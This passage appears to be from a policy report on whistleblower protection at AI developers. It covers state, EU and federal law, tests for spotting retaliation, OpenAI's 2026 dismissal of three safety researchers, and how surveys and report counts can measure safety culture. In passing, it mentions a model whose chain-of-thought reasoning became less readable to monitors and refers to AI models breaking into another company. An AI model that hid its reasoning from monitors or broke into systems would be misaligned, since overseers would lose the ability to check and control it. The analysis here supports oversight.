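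Under the Senate bill described in Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an employee could take her concern to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back and twice the pay she had lost. Because the bill would protect internal reports, she wouldn't face the choice that *Digital Realty* creates.

The bill has support but has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote in favour of it to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the bill in that committee and recorded no hearings or amendments. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again, so anyone setting up a reporting channel in December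 2026 can't rely on it becoming law.

State law therefore matters more, although federal law can override SB 53. New York's RAISE Act also regulates frontier developers, but it may not give staff there the same rights as SB 53.

### Vague thresholds and trade secrets

Critics can fairly object that employees have to guess how a court will read these laws. SB 53 sets no probability threshold for a "foreseeable and material" risk, and two experts could disagree about whether a model might injure 30 people or 300. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) nevertheless credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring employers to post notices of staff rights.

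One reply is that the employee needs only reasonable cause for a concern, even if it turns out to be wrong. Bullock and Arnold add that US federal employees already have similar protection for reporting "substantial and specific" dangers. They acknowledge that such wording will probably exclude highly speculative fears. That may be sensible for a law against retaliation, but many early warnings about AI are speculative, including some that turn out to be correct. A company's own channel should accept these warnings even if the law doesn't protect the people who raise them.

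Companies also worry that a disgruntled employee could hand trade secrets to a competitor while claiming to report a danger. Bullock and Arnold answer that the federal bill protects only reports made to suitable officials or within the company, and SB 53 has similar limits. California also exempts these reports from its public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report to another agency. Under the EU directive, a person may disclose a trade secret only if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest.

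These limits resolve most of the objection, but they don't cover how an employee should collect evidence. Koivula and Koch suggest that photographing a work screen with a personal device is generally safer than taking a screenshot. A photograph could still breach company rules on removing documents, such as OpenAI's, so an employee should get legal advice first.

### Duties by jurisdiction

A company with staff in California and Europe could run one channel that meets the stricter rule on each point. The EU column describes the directive, except where it mentions the AI Office or the Code.

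| Duty or protection | California, SB 53 | European Union | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must run a channel | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Employers with 50 or more workers | No general duty for AI risks |
| Whom the law protects | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff and others | Under Dodd-Frank, people who report to the SEC |
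| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Under Dodd-Frank, breaches of securities law |
| Anonymous reports | The internal channel must accept them | The AI Office accepts them; some national authorities do not | No general duty for AI risks |
| Replies to the reporter | An update every month | Acknowledgement in 7 days and feedback within 3 months | No general duty for AI risks |
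| Reports to directors | Every quarter, except to a person accused of wrongdoing | No fixed schedule | No general duty for AI risks |
| Notice to staff | A permanent display with notices to new and remote staff, or a yearly written notice | The voluntary Code suggests a yearly notice | No general duty for AI risks |

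## Telling retaliation from legitimate discipline

California and the European Union forbid retaliation, but someone first has to decide whether it happened. A company may dismiss an employee who leaks its secrets, even one who has just criticised a launch. People who raise safety concerns are especially exposed to accusations of leaking, because they need test results and design documents to make their case and often work with outside researchers. The company usually keeps its evidence private, and the employee may be unable to respond publicly without revealing the same secrets.

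Suppose that in March an evaluator objects in writing to a launch. In May the company discovers that she sent a test log to her personal email account, which its rules forbid, and dismisses her. Either the objection or the violation could explain the dismissal, so the investigator has to ask whether the company would have dismissed a colleague who sent the same log but had never objected. A California court would ask her employer much the same question.

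### Tests an investigator can apply

Two dates matter most: when the person who chose the punishment learned of the employee's objection, and when the company began looking into her conduct. If an automatic scan flagged the email in February, her objection can't have prompted the inquiry, though it may have influenced the penalty. If a manager asked the security team to search her account the day after her memo, the company has much more to explain. Closeness in time proves little by itself, because launches and accidents produce both objections and leaks. A long gap doesn't rule out retaliation either, since a manager can wait for the next round of redundancies.

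When a company dismisses an employee, it should tell her in writing what she did, when, and which rule she broke. If it first cites one email and then, when she disputes that, cites her attitude, the investigator should doubt both explanations. But a specific letter doesn't rule out retaliation, because a competent lawyer can write one for a manager with a bad motive.

The rule must have existed before the employee broke it, and it must have been written in words that staff could understand. The investigator should ask whether her manager had told her to work on the log at home, and whether the company had ignored the practice until then.

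The most useful evidence is usually how the company treated colleagues who did the same thing. The company can list everyone it caught sending files to a private account in the past two years, with the penalty each received. If 12 of 14 people got a warning, and the company dismissed only the evaluator and a man who sold files to a competitor, it needs a good explanation for dismissing the evaluator. The investigator must also ask how the company caught them. If the security team searched only critics' accounts, it would find only critics' breaches, though each penalty could look fair on its own.

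When an employee faces discipline after criticising a launch, the manager responsible for that launch should have no part in the decision. Keeping him out of the final meeting isn't enough if he made the complaint and chose the evidence. American employment lawyers call it a cat's paw case when a biased manager gets an unbiased one to dismiss someone.

An employee should be able to appeal a disciplinary decision to someone who took no part in it, doesn't work for anyone who did, and can read the whole file. She needs to know the accusation in enough detail to answer it. If the company can't show her a secret document, it can show it to a lawyer whom both sides accept.

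A company might fail one or two of these tests because it acted in a hurry. But haste doesn't explain why it punished a critic more severely than it punished her colleagues and let the manager she had criticised choose the punishment.

### Punishment without a dismissal

Retaliation often leaves no disciplinary letter to examine. A manager can give an evaluator's project to someone else, cut her computing time, hold up her paper or stop inviting her to planning meetings. Each of these may have an innocent explanation, and the manager doesn't have to announce a decision or cite a rule.

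An investigator can compare an employee's position before and after she raises a concern. When she reports it, the person who runs the reporting channel can note her projects, computing allowance, regular meetings and last performance rating. Six months later, he can check them again, along with those of a few teammates. If the whole team lost a third of its computing time, the cut probably had nothing to do with her report. If only she lost it, her manager should explain why. The company can't make this comparison for someone who reported anonymously unless she later gives her name.

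### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Many AI models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which safety staff read for signs of misbehaviour. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes what followed. Security officers questioned several people, including the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety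 nonprofit. A week later, around 1 October, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the break-in. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's own messaging system and Signal.

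Balesni had proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from it before sharing it. When OpenAI dismissed him, it told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

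OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to tell what Wang had done wrong.

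On 8 October the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated with directors and top executives about their outside contacts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let safety researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a further request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader told OpenAI's staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

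OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. The company denied dismissing them or anyone else for raising concerns, and said it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct".

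### What the public record can answer

| Test | What is public | What only OpenAI's files could show |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | OpenAI fired them about a month after the leak, while they were pressing for models it could monitor | When it first suspected them, and who suggested their names |
| Written reason | All three say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled | Whether the investigators recorded one |
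| Prior rule | OpenAI says its policies were clear and it had not approved Signal | The wording of the rules, and what it had allowed Balesni to share |
| Comparable colleagues | OpenAI questioned other people too | Who else used Signal for work, and what happened to them |
| Who decided | Korbak says the head of safety told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him | Who made the decision, and whether the three had criticised that person |
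| Independent appeal | Neither side has mentioned one | Whether a director or an outside lawyer reviewed the evidence |

The timing fits both retaliation and legitimate discipline. A real leak prompted the inquiry, but the leak concerned the subject on which Balesni and Korbak had been most outspoken. Anyone looking for the source would have considered them, whether or not a manager wanted to get rid of them. An investigator should find out whether people who knew the secret but had never complained about it also had to unlock their phones.

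Signal deletes disappearing messages from both phones, so OpenAI can't read what the researchers wrote, and the researchers can't prove that it was harmless. Korbak says that Silicon Valley regards disappearing messages as basic good security. OpenAI has a much stronger case if it had told staff to use only approved apps for work with METR than if half the department used Signal and nobody objected. The company says that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

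The three researchers heard different reasons, which isn't suspicious in itself because they may have broken different rules. But the simultaneous meetings suggest a single decision, and OpenAI has explained it publicly only in general terms. A breach of trust could mean a serious leak or a manager's irritation. OpenAI can reasonably refuse to publish the details, especially if they would reveal a secret design, but it can still tell each researcher privately, in writing, what he or she did wrong.

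Some evidence favours OpenAI. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad to be allowed to say so. Other employees publicly criticised the pace of AI development and kept their jobs. This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired the three simply for public criticism, though managers may have objected to something narrower, such as their efforts to involve outsiders. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the executive in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep METR from seeing the company's intellectual property. Both positions were reasonable, but if Glaese took part in the decision to fire him, someone independent of her should have reviewed it.

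The public record therefore proves neither retaliation nor the misconduct that OpenAI alleges. An independent lawyer could probably resolve much of the dispute by reading the investigation file and interviewing the three researchers and the managers who dismissed them.

### Developments up to December

On 23 October, Balesni and Korbak gave their first interview, to Roose and Newton (2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). They again said that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

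Six days later, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter cites a report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in. It would be useful to compare what happened to those two with the treatment of the three who were fired. The letter set a deadline of 13 November but couldn't compel an answer. By early December, the press did not appear to have reported a reply to the letter or a lawsuit by the three researchers.

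On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, although the three had feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon outside assessment. However, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms give the assessors less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

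California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same day over how it tested its models, blaming a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) lists claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, not retaliation. The case could still produce documents on how managers treated warnings, although the state says OpenAI has so far handed over little beyond what was already public.

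### Exit agreements

A company can also use a contract to keep people quiet before they raise a concern. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo was among those who had refused. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity.

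That month OpenAI removed these terms from its exit papers and released former employees from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them. The threat applied to people whether or not they had complained, so comparing critics with their colleagues would not have exposed it. An assessor has to read the standard exit papers and ask how long people get to sign them.

In July 2024, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI told The Washington Post that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, five senators noted that OpenAI required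 its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide whistleblowing channels, and asked whether it did the same for its own staff.

### Earlier disputed departures

In April 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon could not establish what the alleged leak contained (*OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, later gave his version in an interview, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that foreign spies could steal OpenAI's models, and he shared it with the board after a security incident. He says the human resources department gave him a formal warning for sharing it.

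OpenAI's main stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was that he had shared a document, separate from his security memo, with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that he would have received only a warning if he had not written the memo. If so, OpenAI acknowledged that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned, which is what an investigator would need to establish. But this is only his account, and an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

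A third possible motive is that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman as chief executive for a few days in November 2023. Aschenbrenner says investigators asked him about his team's loyalty to the company. The press has reported much less about Izmailov, who had moved from safety work to reasoning work.

In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who led its product policy team. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic content. OpenAI reportedly told her that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the accusation absolutely false. OpenAI said publicly that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Someone who opposes a product can also mistreat a colleague, so her objection doesn't settle whether the dismissal was retaliation.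 The colleague is also entitled to privacy, and outsiders may never see the evidence.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on the ethics of AI, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had written with colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She said she would agree on a leaving date if Google did not meet certain conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant research and had reached reviewers one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice. If they were right, Google had enforced a two-week rule against her that it often overlooked for others.

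### The effect on those who stay

Remaining employees have to judge a dismissal from what they can see. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so a denial does little to reassure them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. He has an interest in the dispute and no survey has tested his claim, but it is plausible, because people often rely on thin evidence when deciding whether it is safe to speak up. A justified dismissal can therefore frighten as many people as a retaliatory one if the company doesn't explain it.

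Clear rules would help, even if OpenAI never says more about this case. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the internal design of its models. OpenAI could publish a similar list, along with the apps that staff may use. It could also tell staff, without naming anyone, how many people it disciplined for mishandling information in the past two years and what penalties they received.

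### The limits of collected cases

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. The earlier cases are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how often the company retaliates. A dismissal becomes known when the person has the confidence, savings and contacts to dispute it. Lists of cases leave out people who signed an agreement to keep quiet or who lost a project and stayed. They also leave out employees who leaked something, admitted it and left without complaint, so the lists can make fair discipline look rarer than it is.

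An employee can't use even a careful collection such as Beri and Baker's to estimate how likely she is to lose her job for raising a concern, because nobody knows how many people raised similar concerns without suffering for it.

A board can judge better than outsiders whether dismissals were retaliatory, because it can see the cases that never reached the press. Suppose a company dismissed 20 people for mishandling information over three years, and 5 of them had raised safety concerns. If people who had raised concerns made up 5 per cent of the staff who handled the same material, the board would expect about one dismissal among them and should ask why there were five. If they made up a quarter of those staff, it would expect five. The board would still have to read the individual files, since any of the five dismissals could have been retaliatory.

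## Deciding what a survey or a count of reports can measure

To judge whether safety staff can speak freely, a board could survey them twice a year or count the concerns they report. Dismissals give it few cases to judge from, and each comes too late. Some developers will probably publish survey results or report counts, since the EU's Code of Practice treats it as a sign of a healthy risk culture when staff are comfortable raising concerns and reporting channels are well used.

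A number is valid if it measures what people take it to show. Suppose 92 per cent of a company's staff say in a survey that they are comfortable raising concerns, and a director concludes that bad news reaches the company's leaders. The director could be wrong even if the figure is accurate, because an employee who has never had a concern can honestly give that answer, and so can one who complains freely to colleagues but never to managers.

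Validity also depends on what someone uses the number for. If staff sent in 30 reports last year, the company can use that count to work out how many investigators it needs, but not how dangerous its models are.

### Four things a survey might measure

The company should decide what it wants to know before it writes the questions. It could measure safety climate, which is a group's shared beliefs about how much safety matters there and whether speaking up is safe. It could also measure trust in a reporting channel, which depends on whether staff expect a fair hearing and an answer. It can also ask staff whether anyone presses them to soften their findings, or whether their manager understands their work well enough to judge it.

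One of these can be good while another is bad. A team may like and trust a manager who doesn't understand its tests. Another manager may understand the tests well and use that knowledge to tone down a risk assessment. The problems also need different remedies. A company can fix a slow channel by changing its deadlines, but that won't stop a manager from rewriting results. A single "safety culture score" that averages all four would not show which one had gone wrong.

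A board that asks staff only about their managers can become too optimistic about how its organisation handles concerns. England's National Health Service (NHS) asks about managers and organisations separately. In the 2025 NHS Staff Survey (2026), almost seven in ten staff said their immediate manager took effective action to help them with problems. Only 47.59 per cent were confident that their organisation would address a concern, according to Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published*.

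### Six questions for safety staff

| Question | What it measures | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| In the last six months, did anyone ask you to change a finding without giving you new evidence? | Pressure to soften findings | Someone who wrote no findings will also answer no |
| In the last six months, did anyone shorten a test you had planned in order to meet a launch date? | Pressure to soften findings | The shorter test may have been good enough |
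| In the last six months, did you keep an important safety concern to yourself? | Safety climate | The person may have been busy rather than afraid |
| The last time you reported a concern, did you get a reply with reasons before the decision? | Grounds for trusting the channel | People who distrust it most may never have used it |
| If a colleague delayed a launch over a concern that proved mistaken, would it count against him or her at the next review? | Safety climate | The answer may rest on a rumour |
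| Did your manager find a mistake in your last risk assessment, or ask for a check that improved it? | The manager's competence | A careful author may leave nothing to find |

All the questions except the fifth are about events. The usual alternative is a question about general approval, such as "Are you satisfied with how the company handles safety?" Someone who has just received a large share award may answer more favorably than someone who has just lost an argument, even if both have seen the same things at work. They may also disagree about what "satisfied" means.

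An investigator can check reports of specific events, because an event has a date and often a document. For example, if three people say that someone asked them to change a finding, the investigator can compare the drafts. A fall in average satisfaction from 4.1 to 3.8 gives the investigator no particular event or record to check.

The fifth question asks what staff believe because safety climate consists of beliefs. Staff who wrongly think they would be denied a promotion for raising a false alarm will still keep quiet, and the company needs to know that.

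When a survey asks whether something has happened to people, the percentage should be based on those it could have happened to. Suppose 6 of 40 respondents say that someone asked them to change a finding. That is 15 per cent of respondents, but if only 15 of them wrote any findings, it is 40 per cent of those who did. The form should therefore include the option "I wrote no findings".

Once the company has chosen the wording of its survey questions, it shouldn't change it. The NHS reworded three questions in its 2025 survey and can't compare the answers to those three with answers from earlier years.

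### The hospital units that recorded more errors

A count of problems depends on people's willingness to report them, even though it looks more objective than a survey of opinions. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, came across this by accident in a 1996 study. She expected hospital units with good leaders and good working relationships to have fewer drug errors, but they had more recorded errors than other units.

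Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises Edmondson's study of eight units, chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts and visiting the units every day, and by collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, including errors that could have caused harm but didn't. Of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, 159 returned a survey about their unit.

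The units that rated their nurse manager's coaching highly tended to have the highest error rates. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The link became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for the severity of patients' illness, which suggests that it didn't arise because the better units got sicker patients.

She then split the errors by how investigators had learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors they knew about only because staff had volunteered them. It was 0.31, which could easily be chance, for errors that also showed up in the charts. This is what you would expect if staff in better-led units were more willing to report their errors.

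A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error figures, observed and interviewed staff in each of the eight units, then ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, his ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

Edmondson studied only eight units and acknowledged that she could not separate how many errors staff made from how many were detected, so her study doesn't prove that the open units were safer. But it is a good reason not to rank teams by the number of problems they record.

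### Two teams with 35 problems

Suppose that over a year, evaluators on team A find 15 problems with a company's models and report 12. Evaluators on team B find 20 and report 2.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that exist | 15 | 20 |
| Problems the team reports | 12 | 2 |
| Share reported | 80% | 10% |
| Problems management doesn't know about | 3 | 18 |

Managers see only the second row, where team A appears to have six times as many problems as team B. They might send help to team A and praise team B, although team B has more problems and is hiding most of them. If team B then gets a better manager and reports 10 problems the next year, its work will seem to have gotten worse.

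In practice, nobody knows the actual number of problems, shown in the first row, but a company can estimate it by looking for problems in a second way, as the hospital investigators did with the charts. Suppose a reviewer from another department reads a sample of each team's test logs. He finds 5 problems in team A's logs, 4 of which the team had already reported, and 10 in team B's, 1 of which the team had already reported. If those samples are typical, team A reports 80 per cent of its problems and team B reports 10 per cent. Dividing the number of reports by these rates gives an estimate of 15 problems for team A and 20 for team B.

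The estimate is rough. If team B had reported 2 of the 10 problems instead of 1, the same calculation would give a total of 10 problems instead of 20. The method also fails if team B keeps its worst problems out of the logs. Even so, the reviewer has found ten problems that management didn't know about, which is worth a few days of his time.

### How many answers a team's score needs

Edmondson found large differences between units of the same hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she describes openness about mistakes as a property of small work groups, typically 4 to 20 people, rather than of a whole organisation. An average for an entire AI company could therefore hide one frightened team. But a single team's score rests on so few answers that it may reflect the individuals more than the team.

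Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all the variation in individual answers that comes from differences between teams. Suppose it is 0.10. Then 10 per cent of the variation comes from the team people work in, and the other 90 per cent from personal differences, such as temperament or a bad week. When a company averages a team's answers, the personal differences partly cancel out. The reliability of the average with *n* respondents is

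reliability = (*n* × ICC) ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC)

With 8 respondents, reliability is 0.8 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.47, so just under half of the variation between team averages reflects real differences between the teams. The rest depends on who happens to be in them. With 30 respondents, reliability rises to about 0.77.

The last column of this table assumes a five-point scale on which individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, meaning that they typically lie about one point from the average.

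| Respondents in each team | Reliability | Gap between two teams that chance would produce only 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.3 points |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.6 points |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.5 points |

If one team of 8 scores 3.2 and another scores 3.8, a developer shouldn't conclude that the first has a worse manager. The same gap would deserve attention if each team had 30 people. These examples assume an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.10, and a developer would need to calculate its own from past surveys.

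When a company uses a survey to judge the conditions on a team of eight, the average is uncertain even if all eight answer, because eight other people in the same conditions might have answered quite differently. The average is free of sampling error only as a description of those eight people. Surveying them again in six months helps less than finding eight new respondents, because anyone who was gloomy the first time will probably still be gloomy.

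One reasonable correction is to multiply each team's difference from the company average by the reliability of its score. If a team of 8 scores 0.6 points below average and its score has a reliability of 0.47, the best estimate of its real shortfall is about 0.3 points. The company can also combine teams that share a senior manager, or use the scores only to decide where to ask more questions.

Answers about events don't need to be averaged. If one evaluator out of eight says that her manager told her to delete a result, the company has an allegation to investigate, even if the team's average is unreliable.

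### Whether these numbers predict harm

A reliable score is of little use if it doesn't predict anything that matters. The best evidence on safety climate comes from meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. These mostly concern injuries to workers. In 2009 the psychologist Michael Christian and three co-authors compared several personal and workplace factors and found that a group's shared safety climate was most strongly linked to accidents and injuries.

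A year later, Jeremy Beus and three co-authors found that injuries predicted an organisation's climate scores better than the scores predicted injuries. Staff who have just seen a colleague hurt will rate their employer lower, so a bad score can result from a past accident as well as predict a future one. For the same reason, a developer that surveyed its staff a month after its models broke into another company should expect a poor result.

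No developer can check whether its survey predicts catastrophes caused by AI, because these are too rare for researchers to count, unlike injuries at work. A developer could check something smaller, such as whether teams with poor scores in spring have had more gaps in their monitoring by autumn. With a dozen teams, it would take years to learn much from this.

The largest study of report counts is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the American accounting professors Stubben and Welch. It analysed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The study tested whether companies with more reports later get into more trouble, because they have more problems, or less, because managers find out in time. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

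Their summary of an earlier version, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), compares companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system. The heavier user had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 6.9 per cent fewer over three years. It also paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements over those three years. Heavier use was not associated with more whistleblowing to regulators.

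This is evidence against the common assumption that many reports are a bad sign. It can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because the heavy users tended to be older and more profitable than other companies and were less likely to have weak corporate governance. A well-run company might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits without one causing the other. Stubben and Welch controlled for related differences, but only those they could measure.

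The number of reports can also rise for bad reasons. Stubben and Welch mention employees who expect to lose their jobs and make a frivolous complaint to gain legal protection as whistleblowers. Few of the two million reports resembled a warning about an AI model. More than half (54.9 per cent) concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment. Only 0.7 per cent concerned accounting, although US law had required the channels for accounting concerns. If a developer announces that its staff made 60 reports last year, an assessor should ask how many were about the safety of its models.

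### What hotline benchmarks can and can't tell a developer

A company with no reporting history of its own may want to compare itself with others. The largest collection of figures comes from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems. NAVEX also supplied the data for Stubben and Welch's study and, according to AIWI, runs Anthropic's anonymous channel. It benefits commercially if companies believe that more reports are better, but its figures are useful if you know what they include.

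NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 4,052 organisations. In 2025 the median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record, and the middle half received between 0.71 and 4.36. The median organisation took a median of 28 days to close a case, up from 21 the year before, and substantiated 44 per cent of its cases.

A company's reporting rate depends heavily on what it counts. Organisations that recorded only reports from their telephone hotline and website had a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, compared with 2.36 for those that also recorded emails, letters and conversations with managers. Under Anthropic's policy an informal conversation isn't a report, while OpenAI expects managers to pass concerns on, so the two companies' totals might differ even if their staff behaved the same way.

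NAVEX also leaves out any organisation that received fewer than 10 reports in the year. A developer with 400 employees would therefore appear in the figures only if it received at least 2.5 reports per 100 employees, well above the median. If it received six reports, it might think it was doing badly compared with the benchmark, which excludes every company of its size that received so few reports.

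The benchmark is almost useless for a single safety department. Forty people reporting at the median rate would send in about two reports every three years, and none in roughly half of all years. A year without reports is therefore not evidence that the department is safe or that its staff are afraid to report.

The substantiation rate is also hard to interpret. Investigators upheld only 16 per cent of retaliation complaints. Perhaps most were unfounded, but retaliation is also hard to prove, and some investigators may not have tried very hard. Technical concerns may not have a clear verdict, so the company would learn more by recording what it changed in response to them than by counting how many were upheld.

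### The NHS record

The NHS has both a large staff survey and a long series of case counts. Its organisations appoint Freedom to Speak Up guardians, who hear staff concerns outside the usual chain of managers. The guardians received 7,087 cases in the year to March 2018. The later figures in this table come from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026).

| | 2019/20 | 2022/23 | 2025/26 |
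|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 16,199 | 25,209 | 37,770 |
| Cases about patient safety or quality | 23.0% | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Anonymous cases | 12.6% | 9.4% | 12.4% |
| Cases in which the person reported suffering for speaking up | 3.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| People giving feedback who would speak up again | 85.3% | 83.2% | 75.9% |
| People giving feedback who did not know if they would | 6.5% | 6.3% | 14.3% |

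In the 2025 NHS staff survey, 60.29 per cent said they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, down from 61.83 per cent a year earlier. Confidence that the organisation would address the concern fell by about two percentage points. The survey had 766,285 responses, so random variation can't explain these falls, but about half of staff did not answer. Someone who saw only the first row might instead conclude that staff had become much more willing to speak up.

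The survey also doesn't support the theory that staff turned to guardians because their own managers had stopped listening. Scores on three of its four questions about whether immediate managers listen, care and act were the highest in five years. Some of the growth may reflect more guardians with more time. Trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals and other services, had appointed more full-time guardians, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025).

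The breakdown of cases and answers is more useful than the total. Patient safety cases rose from 3,732 to 6,618 over the period in the table, but their share of all cases fell because complaints about colleagues' behaviour and staff wellbeing grew faster. The share of people who would not speak up again hardly changed, at 2.6 per cent in 2019/20 and 2.8 per cent in 2025/26. Most of the fall in "yes" answers was matched by a rise in "I don't know". Perhaps these people were still waiting to see what came of their concern. If so, the NHS could bring many of them back to "yes" by replying sooner.

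National averages also hide large differences between types of trust. In an analysis of the survey results by Patient Safety Learning, a charity, the share of staff who did not say they felt safe to speak up was about 30 per cent in community trusts, 41 per cent in acute hospital trusts and 46 per cent in ambulance trusts.

The series may soon become harder to compare over time. In May 2026 the National Guardian's Office was preparing to close and pass its responsibilities to NHS employers and other bodies, according to its *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026). If those bodies define a case differently, the count could change even if staff act no differently.

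### Indicators to read together

An AI developer could give its board five numbers every six months:

- safety concerns from every route, including meetings and written dissents, per 100 safety staff
- the share of those concerns that got a reply with reasons before the decision
- the share of surveyed staff who kept an important concern to themselves
- the share of those who wrote findings whom someone asked to change one without new evidence
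- the share of problems found by an independent reviewer that staff had already reported

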